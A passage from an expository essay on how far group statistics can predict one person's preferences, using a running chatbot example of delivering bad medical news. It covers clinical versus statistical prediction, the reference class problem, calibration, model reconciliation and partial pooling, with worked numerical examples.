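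A few experiments come close by giving people the rule and letting them depart from it. In one that Dawes and colleagues describe, participants picked which of several baseball players had won an award, after being told that choosing the player from the higher-ranked team was right 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often, and both groups did worse than the rule alone. An earlier experiment on psychiatric diagnosis had a similar result. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried this in only a few settings.

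Grove and Meehl advise departing from the formula only when the case for doing so is very clear. The broken leg meets that standard because anyone can verify the cast and everyone agrees on what it prevents. A clinician's confidence is a much weaker guide. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, which covers 36 studies and 1,485 clinicians, found a correlation of only .15 between confidence and accuracy.

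The same calculation applies to Ruth. The odds that she prefers the softened reply start at 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. Suppose that terse messages are 1.5 times as common among people who like blunt news as among people who prefer it softened (this ratio and the next are invented). Her terseness then lowers the chance that she wants softening from 70 to 61 percent, which is not enough to change the reply. If she instead writes "just tell me straight", and people who like blunt news are 20 times as likely to write that, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Her request, like the hip cast, is strong enough evidence to override the group statistic. A system that overrode it because of her terseness would be making the overconfident clinician's mistake.

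### Does the scoring rule decide the contest?

Recht argues that statistical rules beat clinical intuition "almost by definition", because researchers judge both by their average success. His derivation starts with N people. For each person i, a forecaster has data x_i and makes a prediction p_i, and the outcome y_i is then either 0 or 1. A penalty S(p, y) measures how bad the prediction was. The forecaster's result is the average penalty:

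S_avg = (1/N) Σ S(p_i, y_i)

People with identical data must get the same prediction, since nothing in the data distinguishes them. The sum can therefore run over groups of people who share the same data x. If n_x is the number of people in a group and q_x is the share of them whose outcome is 1, then

S_avg = Σ (n_x/N) [q_x S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) S(p_x, 0)]

Each group's prediction p_x appears only in that group's term, so the forecaster can choose the best prediction for each group separately. That choice depends only on the penalty and on q_x, the rate among people with the same data. If the penalty is the squared error (p − y)², known as the Brier score, the best prediction is q_x. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

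Suppose the system knows only that Ruth belongs to a population in which 70 percent prefer the softened reply. Predicting 0.7 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.25 for predicting 0.5 and 0.30 for predicting 1. No other single prediction has a lower average penalty than 0.7, but the penalty for Ruth, who is among the other 30 percent, is 0.49.

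The derivation limits how well anyone can predict from given data, but it doesn't guarantee that a real formula will reach that limit or that a real expert will fall short of it. Burgess did not try to find the best weights for his 21 facts, and Sarbin's equation used only two. A clinician with a good sense of the true rates could have beaten either one. Clinicians rarely did so, which doesn't follow from the derivation, and Dawes and colleagues offer an explanation. Researchers can split an expert's judgments into random variation, a part that a weighted sum of the facts would reproduce, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition. Studies have consistently found that only the weighted-sum part is related to the outcomes, so experts lose accuracy through inconsistency and their intuition does not make up for it.

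Recht is right, however, that the choice of measure matters. If the aim were to keep the largest penalty for any one person as small as possible, the best prediction would be 0.5 whether the group's rate was 70 percent or 95 percent, and everyone's penalty would be 0.25. Group frequencies would no longer affect the prediction, but the clinician would gain nothing, because changing the measure adds no information about Ruth.

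The best reply can also depend on how harm is measured, even if the frequencies stay the same. Suppose that a blunt reply to someone who wants a soft one does 1 unit of harm, and a soft reply to someone like Ruth does c units. Giving everyone soft replies does an average of 0.3c units of harm per person, and giving everyone blunt replies does 0.7. If c is more than about 2.3, the blunt reply is better even though most people dislike it. A developer who counts every wrong reply equally treats c as 1.

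The derivation also becomes less useful as the data become richer. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts create 1,024 possible groups. With a long enough chat history, every user is in a group of one, and the best prediction for that group is whatever the user turns out to prefer. That is Allport's view again, and it doesn't help anyone predict the preference beforehand. To use other people's outcomes, the forecaster has to decide which differences between people to ignore.

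Recht adds that the rates must hold steady over time, but they often drift, so formulas go out of date. Dawes and colleagues had answered a similar complaint by pointing out that developers can update a formula as results come in, while clinicians seldom learn how their predictions turned out.

### From predicting behavior to learning values

A pooled reward model isn't much like the statistical formulas that predicted well, so their success is weak support for training on pooled preferences. Burgess's tally used 21 facts about each prisoner to predict success on parole. A pooled reward model uses no facts about the user beyond what the prompt contains, which is closer to giving every prisoner the same odds. The studies support combining facts about a person by a consistent rule, which can also use data about other people. Dawes and colleagues cite an analysis of 82 law schools in which the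 best formula for predicting grades at each school generally came from moving that school's own estimates partway toward the average for all schools.

Meehl's demand for scorekeeping applies to personalized systems. Suppose a chatbot reads Ruth's past conversations and concludes that she wants blunt news. That judgment is not necessarily statistical prediction just because a machine made it. Grove and Meehl warn that a computer's interpretation of a psychological test may follow fixed steps without resting on any record of how often such interpretations are right. Recht uses "statistical prediction" more broadly, equating it with machine learning and today's AI. On either definition, a developer can collect the cases in which the system departed from the average reply and check how often the user preferred the result. An overall accuracy figure would hide how often these departures succeed,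 because the personalized system and the average agree in most cases.

A chatbot can learn how Ruth wants to hear bad news by asking her, whereas a parole board can't learn whether a prisoner will reoffend by asking him. If guessing that she wants softening has a 30% chance of being wrong, a question that gets a reliable answer is worthwhile whenever the trouble of asking is less than 0.3 times as bad as a wrong reply. When illness leaves a patient unable to answer, others have to predict her treatment choices, and group statistics become more important again. But if the chatbot asks Ruth after she shares her scan whether she would like the facts first or a gentler introduction, she will guess that the news is bad, so it would be better to ask before she shares it.

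Meehl's comparisons also required a short list of possible outcomes. Recht notes that Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, and advice to a patient is open-ended. Comparison data turn part of this problem into one that Meehl studied, predicting which of two finished replies Ruth will choose. But Ruth may want a list of questions for her oncologist instead of either reply, and even a rule that perfectly predicts her choice between the two would not reveal that.

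Whether a reply served Ruth also depends partly on her own opinion of it, which may change once she has thought it over, whereas whether a parolee returns to prison does not depend on his opinion of the prediction. Frequencies can help predict Ruth's first opinion or her later one, but they can't show which should count.

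## The reference class problem and the choice of comparison group

Anyone who uses other people's preferences to predict Ruth's has to decide which people to use. Retired nurses and women over seventy, for instance, may want different replies. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose frequencies are used to estimate a single case. Even Grove and Meehl, who defended applying group statistics to individuals, accepted that the problem is real.

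The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in 1866. Every individual has countless properties, he wrote, and so belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes of things." His example was John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Death rates for Englishmen of fifty and for people with tuberculosis give Smith different chances of reaching 61. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named the problem and advised using the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that the problem arises for every theory of probability that is meant to guide belief, including theories that don't define probability as a frequency.

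### Is there a true probability for one person?

The reference class problem includes a metaphysical question, whether one person has a single true probability at all, and an epistemic question, which group to use when the data are limited.

The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defined probability by frequencies in long series, called it "total nonsense" to assign a probability to an individual. Hájek answers that probabilities are always conditional. On this view, "the probability that John Smith reaches 61" is incomplete without a condition such as "given that he is an Englishman of fifty."

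Data on outcomes can't settle the metaphysical question. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. Every day might have a 50 percent chance of rain, or God might have picked the rainy days at random before time began, so that each day's chance was always either 0 or 100 percent. The weather records would look the same. Preferences are easier to study because a developer can ask Ruth the same question twice, whereas no one can repeat a day to see whether it rains again. If she firmly prefers blunt news, her true probability of wanting it is 1. The epistemic question remains, because the system has to reply before it has learned her preference.

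### Why the narrowest group isn't always best

Suppose Martin, a retired engineer of 74, sends the chatbot a scan report like Ruth's. In an invented dataset, 40 percent of people over 70 want blunt medical news, and 75 percent of engineers do. Martin's age suggests he would prefer a softened reply, but his occupation suggests he would prefer a blunt one.

Reichenbach would advise looking at engineers over 70, but the dataset has only three of them. Suppose two of the three want blunt news. That result would occur 42 percent of the time if the true rate in this group were 75 percent, and 29 percent of the time if it were 40 percent, so it barely helps us choose between the two rates. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 9 to 99 percent.

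A narrower group is more relevant to Martin, but its rate is less certain. Suppose that the true rate among engineers over 70 is 60 percent. The rate for all engineers is then wrong by 15 points, however many engineers the developer surveys. A sample of n engineers over 70 gives the right answer on average, but its typical error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

which is 28 points for three people and 5 points for a hundred. The narrow group becomes the better guide once it has 11 people. A developer can't do this calculation in practice, because it uses the 60 percent figure that the developer is trying to find. (There are also formulas that blend a small group with a larger one.) Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, describe the same trade-off in life insurance. If an insurer requires everyone in the group to match a customer in every way, the group is empty,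 and each way of loosening the match gives a different death rate.

The right figure for Martin could lie outside the range of 40 to 75 percent. Suppose, as in Ruth's case, that 30 percent of all users want blunt news. Both of Martin's groups then want it more often than average. If age and occupation are unrelated both among people who want blunt news and among people who don't, Bayes' rule gives Martin an 82 percent chance of wanting it. If age and occupation are related, the figure could be much lower, and three people are too few to show whether they are.

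Sometimes the overlap between groups determines the answer. Roth and Tolbert discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout. His chance of having sneaked in is 99 percent if he counts as a spectator, 10 percent if he counts as a Scout and 33 percent if he counts as a Canadian. The counts show that Alfred paid, although Roth and Tolbert present this as a case with no clear basis for choosing a group. If no one who paid belonged to both groups, nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people. Only ten paid, so at least one of them was both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred fits that description. Real data seldom allow such a deduction, but a forecaster who considered only one group would have missed it here.

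### Valid models that disagree about the same patient

Medical risk models show how much the choice of comparison group can matter. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reviews a study that applied two models of death in intensive care to the same 11,320 patients. The models performed about equally well overall, and their average predictions differed by only one percentage point. But their predictions for the same patient differed by between 10 and 20 points for 19.1 percent of patients, and by more than 20 points for another 19.8 percent. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, but they had only three in common (coma, blood oxygen and creatinine, a measure of kidney function), so each model in effect compared the patient with a different group.

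Such gaps can change treatment. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three validated scores for heart disease risk. Guidelines recommend aspirin for people at high risk but not those at low risk. For at least 60 percent of the people who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

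Stern uses a small example to show how equally accurate models can give the same patient different risks. Three of six patients will have a medical event. A model divides the six into a high-risk half, where two of three have the event, and a low-risk half, where one of three does. There are nine such divisions, all equally accurate. Each patient who will have the event is in the high-risk half in six of the divisions and in the low-risk half in the other three, so that patient's risk is 67 or 33 percent depending on the model.

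Stern concludes from such cases that individuals have no unique risk. Disagreement between models doesn't prove that, since a model using all 22 intensive care factors might separate patients better than either original model did. Stern's practical advice that a risk estimate should state the factors behind it is easier to accept, because the estimate is the risk given those factors.

### What calibration guarantees

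Developers often check predicted probabilities for calibration. A model is calibrated if, among all the people to whom it gives a probability r, the share who turn out to have the outcome is also r:

P(outcome | prediction = r) = r

Höltgen (2026) explains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that calibration shows how many events will occur but not which ones. If 70 percent of users want the softened reply, a model that gives every user a 70 percent chance of wanting it is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish Ruth from anyone else. Calibrated models can also give the same person different probabilities. Martin is an engineer over 70. A model based only on age can correctly give people over 70 a 40 percent chance of wanting blunt news, while a model based only on occupation correctly gives engineers a 75 percent chance.

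A stricter standard requires calibration within each of several groups, such as men and women. Many writers on algorithmic fairness say that a score then "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that people belong to many groups at once. Ruth is a woman and a nurse, and a model might be calibrated for women but not for nurses. Adding more groups can't fully solve this, because any imperfect model is miscalibrated for the group of people it is wrong about.

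Developers can still make a model's average prediction match the data in each of many groups at once, which computer scientists call multicalibration. This takes more data when the smallest group is smaller. Martin's group would be too small to include. A model could match the averages for people over 70 and for engineers while giving Martin almost any probability, because a handful of people hardly affects either average.

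Unlimited data would constrain the predictions much more. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) starts from individual probabilities and asks what group frequencies imply about them. If two forecasters have the same information about each person, and both stay calibrated on every subset of cases that a computer program could select using that information, their predictions must eventually agree in an endless series of cases. Dawid concludes that this comes close to defining an individual's risk, but only relative to a particular set of information, and that the resulting values are typically impossible to compute. If a system learned one more fact about Martin, his probability could change even if the earlier figure was not a mistake.

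### Making two models agree

Roth and colleagues offer a procedure that works with limited data. It finds everyone for whom two models' predictions differ by more than a chosen margin, such as 5 percentage points. It splits these people into two groups according to which model's prediction is higher, and compares the predictions with actual outcomes in each group.

Suppose that one model predicts from age and the other from occupation, and that for 10 percent of users the occupation model gives a higher chance of wanting blunt news. Among these users its predictions average 70 percent, while the age model's average 40 percent. The two averages are 30 points apart, so whatever the true rate is, at least one of them must be wrong by 15 points or more. If fresh data show that 60 percent of these users want blunt news, the age model is off by 20 points and the occupation model by 10. The procedure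 corrects the age model, which has the larger error, by adding 20 points to its prediction for each person in the set. The model's average squared error falls by the set's share of users times the square of the correction:

0.10 × 0.20² = 0.004

The procedure then looks for disagreements again and makes further corrections. Each correction reduces one model's squared error by at least a fixed amount. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop, and it stops only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

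Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points would bring two models within 5 points of each other for 95 percent of people. This rough estimate leaves out constant factors and assumes the models start with an average squared error of at most 0.1. Predicting 70 percent for everyone in Ruth's case has an error of 0.21, which would raise the estimate to about 49,000. The number of data points needed does not grow with the amount of detail in each person's record, so the models could use a user's whole chat history.

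The result means that when two equally accurate models disagree about many people, a developer can use the disagreement to improve at least one of them instead of choosing between them arbitrarily. These corrections reduce error, but they stop once the models agree, and both may still be far from the truth at that point.

Two models may also still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine a man named Kasey who is in the last 1 percent, and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They answer that few people are in his position, so an institution can send such cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favors the person. A chatbot can more easily ask the user, and it could use disagreement between two models to decide when a question is worth asking.

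That signal would not help Ruth if both models gave her a 70 percent chance of wanting the softened reply. Because the models agreed, the procedure would not change their predictions, and both would be wrong about her. People with idiosyncratic preferences are especially at risk of this error. Roth and colleagues also describe a version in which anyone can contest a model by naming a group for which its average prediction is wrong. This version rejects a challenge if the group is too small, so Ruth could not contest the model for herself alone.

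### Does the problem dissolve?

Höltgen argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem." On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method that turns selected facts about a situation into a number, and there is no true probability for that number to match. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, a figure that presumably came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Dawid asks whether she was right to treat it as her own risk. Höltgen answers that she was, as long as she understood that the figure depended on the doctors' method.

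Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so Höltgen advises choosing one that is likely to be calibrated on the cases that matter for the decision. If getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, the best policy is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25 percent. If the forecasts are calibrated both above and below that threshold, a person can work out in advance how well the policy will do over many days, without any theory of what the chance of rain on a single day really is.

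This removes the metaphysical question but not the epistemic one. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly objects that an earlier proposal, to treat probabilities about individuals as degrees of belief, doesn't settle which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs. In Höltgen's version, choosing a group becomes choosing the cases on which to be calibrated, and people with different interests will choose differently. A developer may care about the total over all users, for whom a flat 70 percent is calibrated, but that figure is a poor guide for Ruth's own questions, which are what she cares about.

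Höltgen also acknowledges that the account works less well when there are only a few high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, because we can't expect predictions to be calibrated on so small a set. Ruth may receive only one or two scan reports like this in her life.

### Describing a user

A system can describe a user by demographics, by a persona or by past choices, and each description places the user in a different comparison group. Roth and Tolbert note that training a machine learning model amounts to finding such groups automatically, so using a more sophisticated model doesn't avoid the reference class problem.

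A developer can count the members of a demographic group, but the group label can crowd out better evidence about an individual. Roth and Tolbert recount an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed the Black historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so statistics on race alone might have supported her guess. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin, a member, did not. A chatbot would make the same kind of mistake if it softened the news for Ruth because of her age and sex after she had written "just tell me straight".

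A persona is a short written description, such as "a retired nurse who hates fuss". A language model must interpret it using what it has learned from other people's writing, even though a persona seems more personal than a list of demographic labels. The comparison group is now hidden, and nobody can check how many people it includes. Two language models may also make different predictions from the same persona, just as Höltgen points out that two mortality tables can give different figures for the same kind of person.

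Past choices are more direct evidence. A system can use them to find users whose choices resemble Ruth's, but it must decide which choices to compare, because the people who share her dislike of emoji may not share her wish for blunt news about a scan.

### A person's own history as a reference class

Using only Ruth's own choices seems to avoid the problem, since nobody else is in the group. But her past choices are also a collection of cases that differ from one another, and the system has to decide which of them resemble the present one. Suppose that she has chosen between a blunt and a softened reply 120 times (the figures are again invented):

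| Past choices | Number | Share blunt |
|---|---|---|
| All topics | 120 | 45% |
| Health questions | 20 | 70% |
| All topics since she became ill | 30 | 30% |
| Bad news about her own health | 2 | 100% |

Ruth's whole history slightly favors the softened reply, her health questions favor the blunt one, and her recent choices favor the softened one more strongly. The closest match has only two cases, so the sample is too small, as it was with the three engineers over 70. Her recent choices may show that illness has changed what she wants, or only that she has lately been asking about things like condolence letters, where anyone might prefer a gentler tone.

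Other people's data can also help a system learn which parts of Ruth's history to rely on when working out what she wants. A developer can check, across many users, whether choices about health predict later choices about health better than choices about recipes do, and how quickly old choices stop being informative. The developer could even put two rules for selecting past choices through the reconciliation procedure, since thousands of users together can supply the data that Ruth's 120 choices can't. The winning rule would still be one that works for most users. If Ruth is as direct about scans as she is about recipes, a rule that discards her choices about recipes will throw away good evidence about her, and showing that will take more of her own choices.

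## How much a person's own data can correct the average

Ruth's two past choices about bad news are too few to rely on alone, but using only the population average would leave them out. Partial pooling estimates a quantity for one person as a weighted mix of that person's own data and the population average, giving the person's data more weight as they accumulate. Statisticians also call it shrinkage, because it pulls each person's estimate toward the average.

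### The best weight

Suppose a score measures how blunt each user wants health news to be. The average score is m, and people's true scores vary around it with variance t², the between-person variance. The system can't observe a person's true score, θ. It has n answers from that person, each equal to θ plus noise with variance s², which comes from things like mood and inattention. If ȳ is the average of those answers, the system's estimate is

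wȳ + (1 − w)m

and its expected squared error for that person is

w²s²/n + (1 − w)²(θ − m)²

The first term is the noise in the person's answers. The second is the bias from pulling the estimate toward the average. Across the whole population, (θ − m)² averages t², so the average error is w²s²/n + (1 − w)²t². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = n / (n + s²/t²)

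A person's own data and the population average count equally when the person has given s²/t² answers. This number is higher when answers are noisy and lower when people differ a lot.

Suppose the average score is 50, people's true scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 20. Then s²/t² is 400/100, or 4, so after four answers the weight is 0.5. The system's squared error would average 100 if it used only each person's own answers (400/4), and also if it gave everyone a score of 50 (10²). Mixing the two evenly gives an average squared error of 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 50, half that of either method alone.

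### Best on average, worse for Ruth

Suppose Ruth's true score is 80, which is extreme even among people who like blunt news. Using only her own four answers would give an expected squared error of 100. Partial pooling pulls her estimate halfway back to 50, putting her at 65 on average, so the expected squared error is 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 30² = 250. Her error is therefore two and a half times as large as it would be without pooling, even though pooling halves the error for the population. It is still much smaller than the error of 900 from using the population average alone.

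More answers reduce the damage:

| Answers per person | Weight on own answers | Error using own answers only | Average error with partial pooling | Ruth's error with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 400 | 80 | 592 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 11 | 10 | 18 |

With four answers, partial pooling is more accurate than a person's own data alone for everyone whose true score is within about 17 points, or 1.7 standard deviations, of the average. If scores follow a normal distribution, that is about 92 percent of people, and pooling is less accurate for the other 8 percent. With 36 answers, pooling is less accurate for about 15 percent, but by a much smaller margin.

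Some people would do better with no personalization. Someone whose true score is 50 has an error of zero if the system ignores their answers and an error of 25 if it gives their four answers half the weight. In this example, the average is the best choice for the 44 percent of people whose true scores are within about 6 points of it.

The system's treatment of Ruth is reasonable, though, because four noisy answers can't distinguish her from everyone else whose answers average 80. The average true score in that group is 65. Most of them are moderately blunt people who happened to give blunt answers, and only about 2 percent have a true score of 80 or more.

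Statisticians have known about this trade-off since Charles Stein's work in the 1950s. He proved that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once, pulling the separate averages toward a common point can lower the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. The James–Stein estimator does this, using the data to set the amount of pull. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, applies it to 18 baseball players' batting averages early in the 1970 season, when each had batted 45 times. The method gave a player's own record only about a fifth of the weight, and its total squared error in predicting the rest of the season was 72 percent lower than that of the players' early averages.

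The James–Stein method lowers the total error but can raise the error for an individual case. In a simulation in the same chapter, it lowered the errors for nine of ten cases but raised the error for the tenth, which was far from the others, from 1.08 to 2.04. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) makes the same point about ten New York hospitals that performed heart bypass surgery. The method cut the estimated total error from 10 to about 4.5, and it lowered the top hospital's quality score from 2.05 to 0.64. No method can guarantee a smaller error for every hospital whatever their true scores, so smaller errors for some hospitals have to make up for larger errors for others. Morris and Lysy ask whether hospital administrators would agree to count every hospital's errors equally.

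The guarantee changes if each true score is a random draw from the population. Shrinkage can then lower the expected error for every hospital, because the calculation averages over all the scores each one might have had. If Ruth doesn't know how her tastes compare with other people's, she should welcome partial pooling, because it would halve her expected error. But she has good reason to object if she knows that she likes her news much blunter than most people do. She may well know this, and telling the system would help it more than giving it another noisy answer.

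A developer can also limit how far the system moves anyone's estimate away from their own data. Statisticians call this a limited translation estimator. In Ruth's case, a limit of 10 points would reduce her expected error from 250 to about 178, while the population's average error would rise only from 50 to about 53 (assuming normal distributions). In the baseball data, Roberto Clemente hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats. The James–Stein method predicted .294 for the rest of the season and would have predicted .334 with a similar limit; he hit .346. The limit reduced the method's overall advantage by only about a tenth.

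People like Ruth can also make the method less useful for everybody else. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) notes that exceptional cases reduce the James–Stein estimator's overall benefit. A few extreme scores make the population look more varied than most of it is, so the method pulls everyone's estimate toward the average less than it should.

The expected error also depends heavily on which average the system pulls toward. If the system pulled Ruth's four answers toward a retired nurses' average of 70 instead of 50, with the same spread among nurses, the expected error would be 50 instead of 250. The reference class problem therefore remains, but it matters less as Ruth gives more answers. With 36 answers, using the nurses' average would lower the expected error only from 18 to 10.

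### Separating lasting differences from noise

The best weight depends on both t² and s², and a developer who has only one answer from each person can't estimate them separately. In the example, single answers have a variance of 500 across people, with 100 from differences in true scores and 400 from noise. The total would also be 500 if true scores had a variance of 400 and the noise only 100, but the best weight after four answers would then be 0.94. If everyone had the same true score and all 500 were noise, the best weight would be zero, and using 0.5 would only add error to every estimate.

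This is the problem of waverers and firm camps again, and asking the same question twice helps here too. Test–retest reliability measures how closely a person's answers match when someone asks the same questions again. If the noise on the two occasions is independent, the correlation between people's first and second answers is

ρ = t² / (t² + s²)

and the best weight becomes nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). In the example, ρ is 0.2, which gives a weight of 0.5 after four answers, as before.

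There is little evidence of this kind about chatbot replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 percent when the first preference was strong and 59 percent when it was slight.

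A person who picks their favored reply 80 percent of the time would give the same answer twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. If everyone in the study were like that, a system that always predicted each person's favored reply would still be right about only 80 percent of their answers. The 80 percent figure is rough, because people could also answer that the replies were about the same, and ten people are too few to give a precise rate. Even so, developers should not expect held-out accuracy to approach 100 percent.

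People seem to be more consistent about some moral choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person did three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated choices about 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

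Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In every group, these individual models still made fewer errors than a language model trained on everyone's choices together. This fits the formula, which would give nearly all the weight to each person's own data because each had made at least 180 choices. However, the individual and pooled models were of different types, so the gap may not be due entirely to pooling.

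The formula treats every change in a person's answers as noise, but some reflect a real change in preference. Over the sessions, many participants came to rely more heavily on the factor they considered most important. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could reflect fatigue or a more settled view, and that choices alone can't show which. Suppose Ruth now wants gentler news because illness has changed her. A system that assumes her preferences are fixed will treat her answers as unusually noisy and pull its estimate of her preferences further toward the average. It will also keep averaging in old answers that no longer apply.

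The noise also differs from person to person. One annotator in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. If one user's answers have a noise level of 10 and another's have a noise level of 40, the best weights to give their own answers, after four answers each, are 0.8 and 0.2. A weight of 0.5 for both would be too low for the first user and too high for the second.

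Collecting more answers from a person helps only if the errors tend to cancel out. In a dataset of ratings of how harmful various prompts were, the more inconsistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points lower on average than the other half did. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* takes this as evidence that inconsistent answers tend to err in one direction. Some of the gap may come from the scale, since people who rate most prompts close to 100 have little room to vary. But if inconsistent answers do tend to err in one direction, collecting more of them won't remove the bias.

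### Which answers count

The formula also assumes that all n answers measure the same thing. Ruth's 120 past choices covered many topics, and her general taste for bluntness may explain only a little of what she wants on any one of them.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured this with survey data from about 2,000 people who answered some of the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. The researchers subtracted the average answer to each question and divided the remaining variation into three parts:

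| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| A person's general tendency across questions | 6.4% |
| A person's lasting view on the particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

More than 60 percent of the variation was therefore stable, but most of that was specific to the individual question. By the partial pooling formula, a single earlier answer to the same question should account for about 37 percent of the variation in later answers (0.612 × 0.612). An average of the person's answers to other questions could account for at most 6.4 percent, however many it included, because it captures only the person's general tendency.

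A system can do better by learning which questions are related. In the same data, a regression used other participants' answers to find useful patterns in each person's earlier survey record. It accounted for about 15 percent, still less than half of what one direct answer should provide.

If preferences about chatbot replies follow the same pattern, Ruth's two choices about bad news could be more useful than a hundred choices about recipes. But the pattern may not hold, because someone who dislikes emoji in recipes probably dislikes them elsewhere, whereas an answer to a survey question about a particular policy is less likely to carry over to other questions.

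### Do people really rank chatbots differently?

A study that doesn't account for noise can make people look much more different than they are. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two unnamed models and pick the better one. They ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 users who had made at least 25 comparisons, then compared each ranking with the overall one using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

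Gârbacea and colleagues scored the models in two ways. Elo, a rating system from chess, adjusts two models' ratings after each comparison, while the Bradley–Terry method fits all the comparisons at once. The average correlation between a user's own ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo and 0.04 using Bradley–Terry. Using Bradley–Terry, 57 percent of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that overall rankings don't reflect most users' preferences.

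These users made about 59 comparisons each on average. Each comparison involves two models, so with 20 models, each appeared only about six times per user. The standard error of a model's win rate for one user is then roughly

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5.9) ≈ 0.2

A model that would win 60 percent of comparisons in the long run has a 46 percent chance of winning no more than three of its six. Low correlations would therefore appear even if every user had exactly the same tastes. If the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the expected correlation between one user's win rates and the true ones would be about

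√(0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²)) ≈ 0.45

which is close to the Elo result. If the standard deviation were 0.15, the figure would be about 0.6, leaving some room for real differences in taste. This is a rough calculation. It assumes that every model appeared equally often and faced similar opponents, and it uses win rates instead of the study's own ratings.

Noise of this size does not by itself explain a correlation of 0.04. Since both figures come from the same votes, differences in taste can't explain the gap between them. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry scores are more sensitive to individual preferences, but it is more likely that these scores are unstable when data are scarce. If a model wins all of its few comparisons, its best-fitting Bradley–Terry score is infinite unless the software limits it. Elo ratings start at the same value and move by at most 32 points per comparison,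 which limits how far a few comparisons can move them and acts as a crude form of shrinkage.

The study's statistical tests show that the average Elo correlation is reliably above zero, but not how high it would be if everyone had the same tastes. Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' ratings of models from the topics and style of their questions. Their error on Elo ratings was 35 percent lower than when they predicted the average ratings for every user. That would be better evidence of stable differences, but the test used only 18 users, and the researchers had chosen their prediction model's design based on its performance on those same 18.

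A simple check would be to randomly split each user's votes in half and rank the models from each half. If users have distinct tastes, one user's two rankings should match each other more closely than they match a ranking from half of another user's votes. If they don't, the data provide no evidence of individual rankings, although the check could miss modest differences because there are so few votes per user.

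*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* uses more than 115,000 votes from the same website, now called Arena, to estimate how widely tastes vary, rather than ranking models separately for each user. It then simulates users with tastes drawn from the estimated distribution. For 53 percent of the simulated users, the best single model differed from the best model for the average user. This is stronger evidence that people differ than a ranking based on six appearances per model.

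The paper also simulated how quickly a system could learn a new user's tastes with a method much like partial pooling. The system started from the population's distribution of tastes, updated it after each choice the user made, and used the result to pick among ten models' replies. Ten comparisons closed 29 percent of the gap between using average tastes and knowing the user's tastes perfectly, and 40 comparisons closed 58 percent.

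Both results assume that a user's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. The data link few votes to the same person, and those mostly come from a single sitting, so the paper can't distinguish lasting differences between people from changes in one person's tastes between votes. If much of the variation comes from such changes, a system would learn less from 40 comparisons than the simulation suggests. Testing this would require the same people to make repeated choices over a longer period.

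## Reward models fitted to individual users

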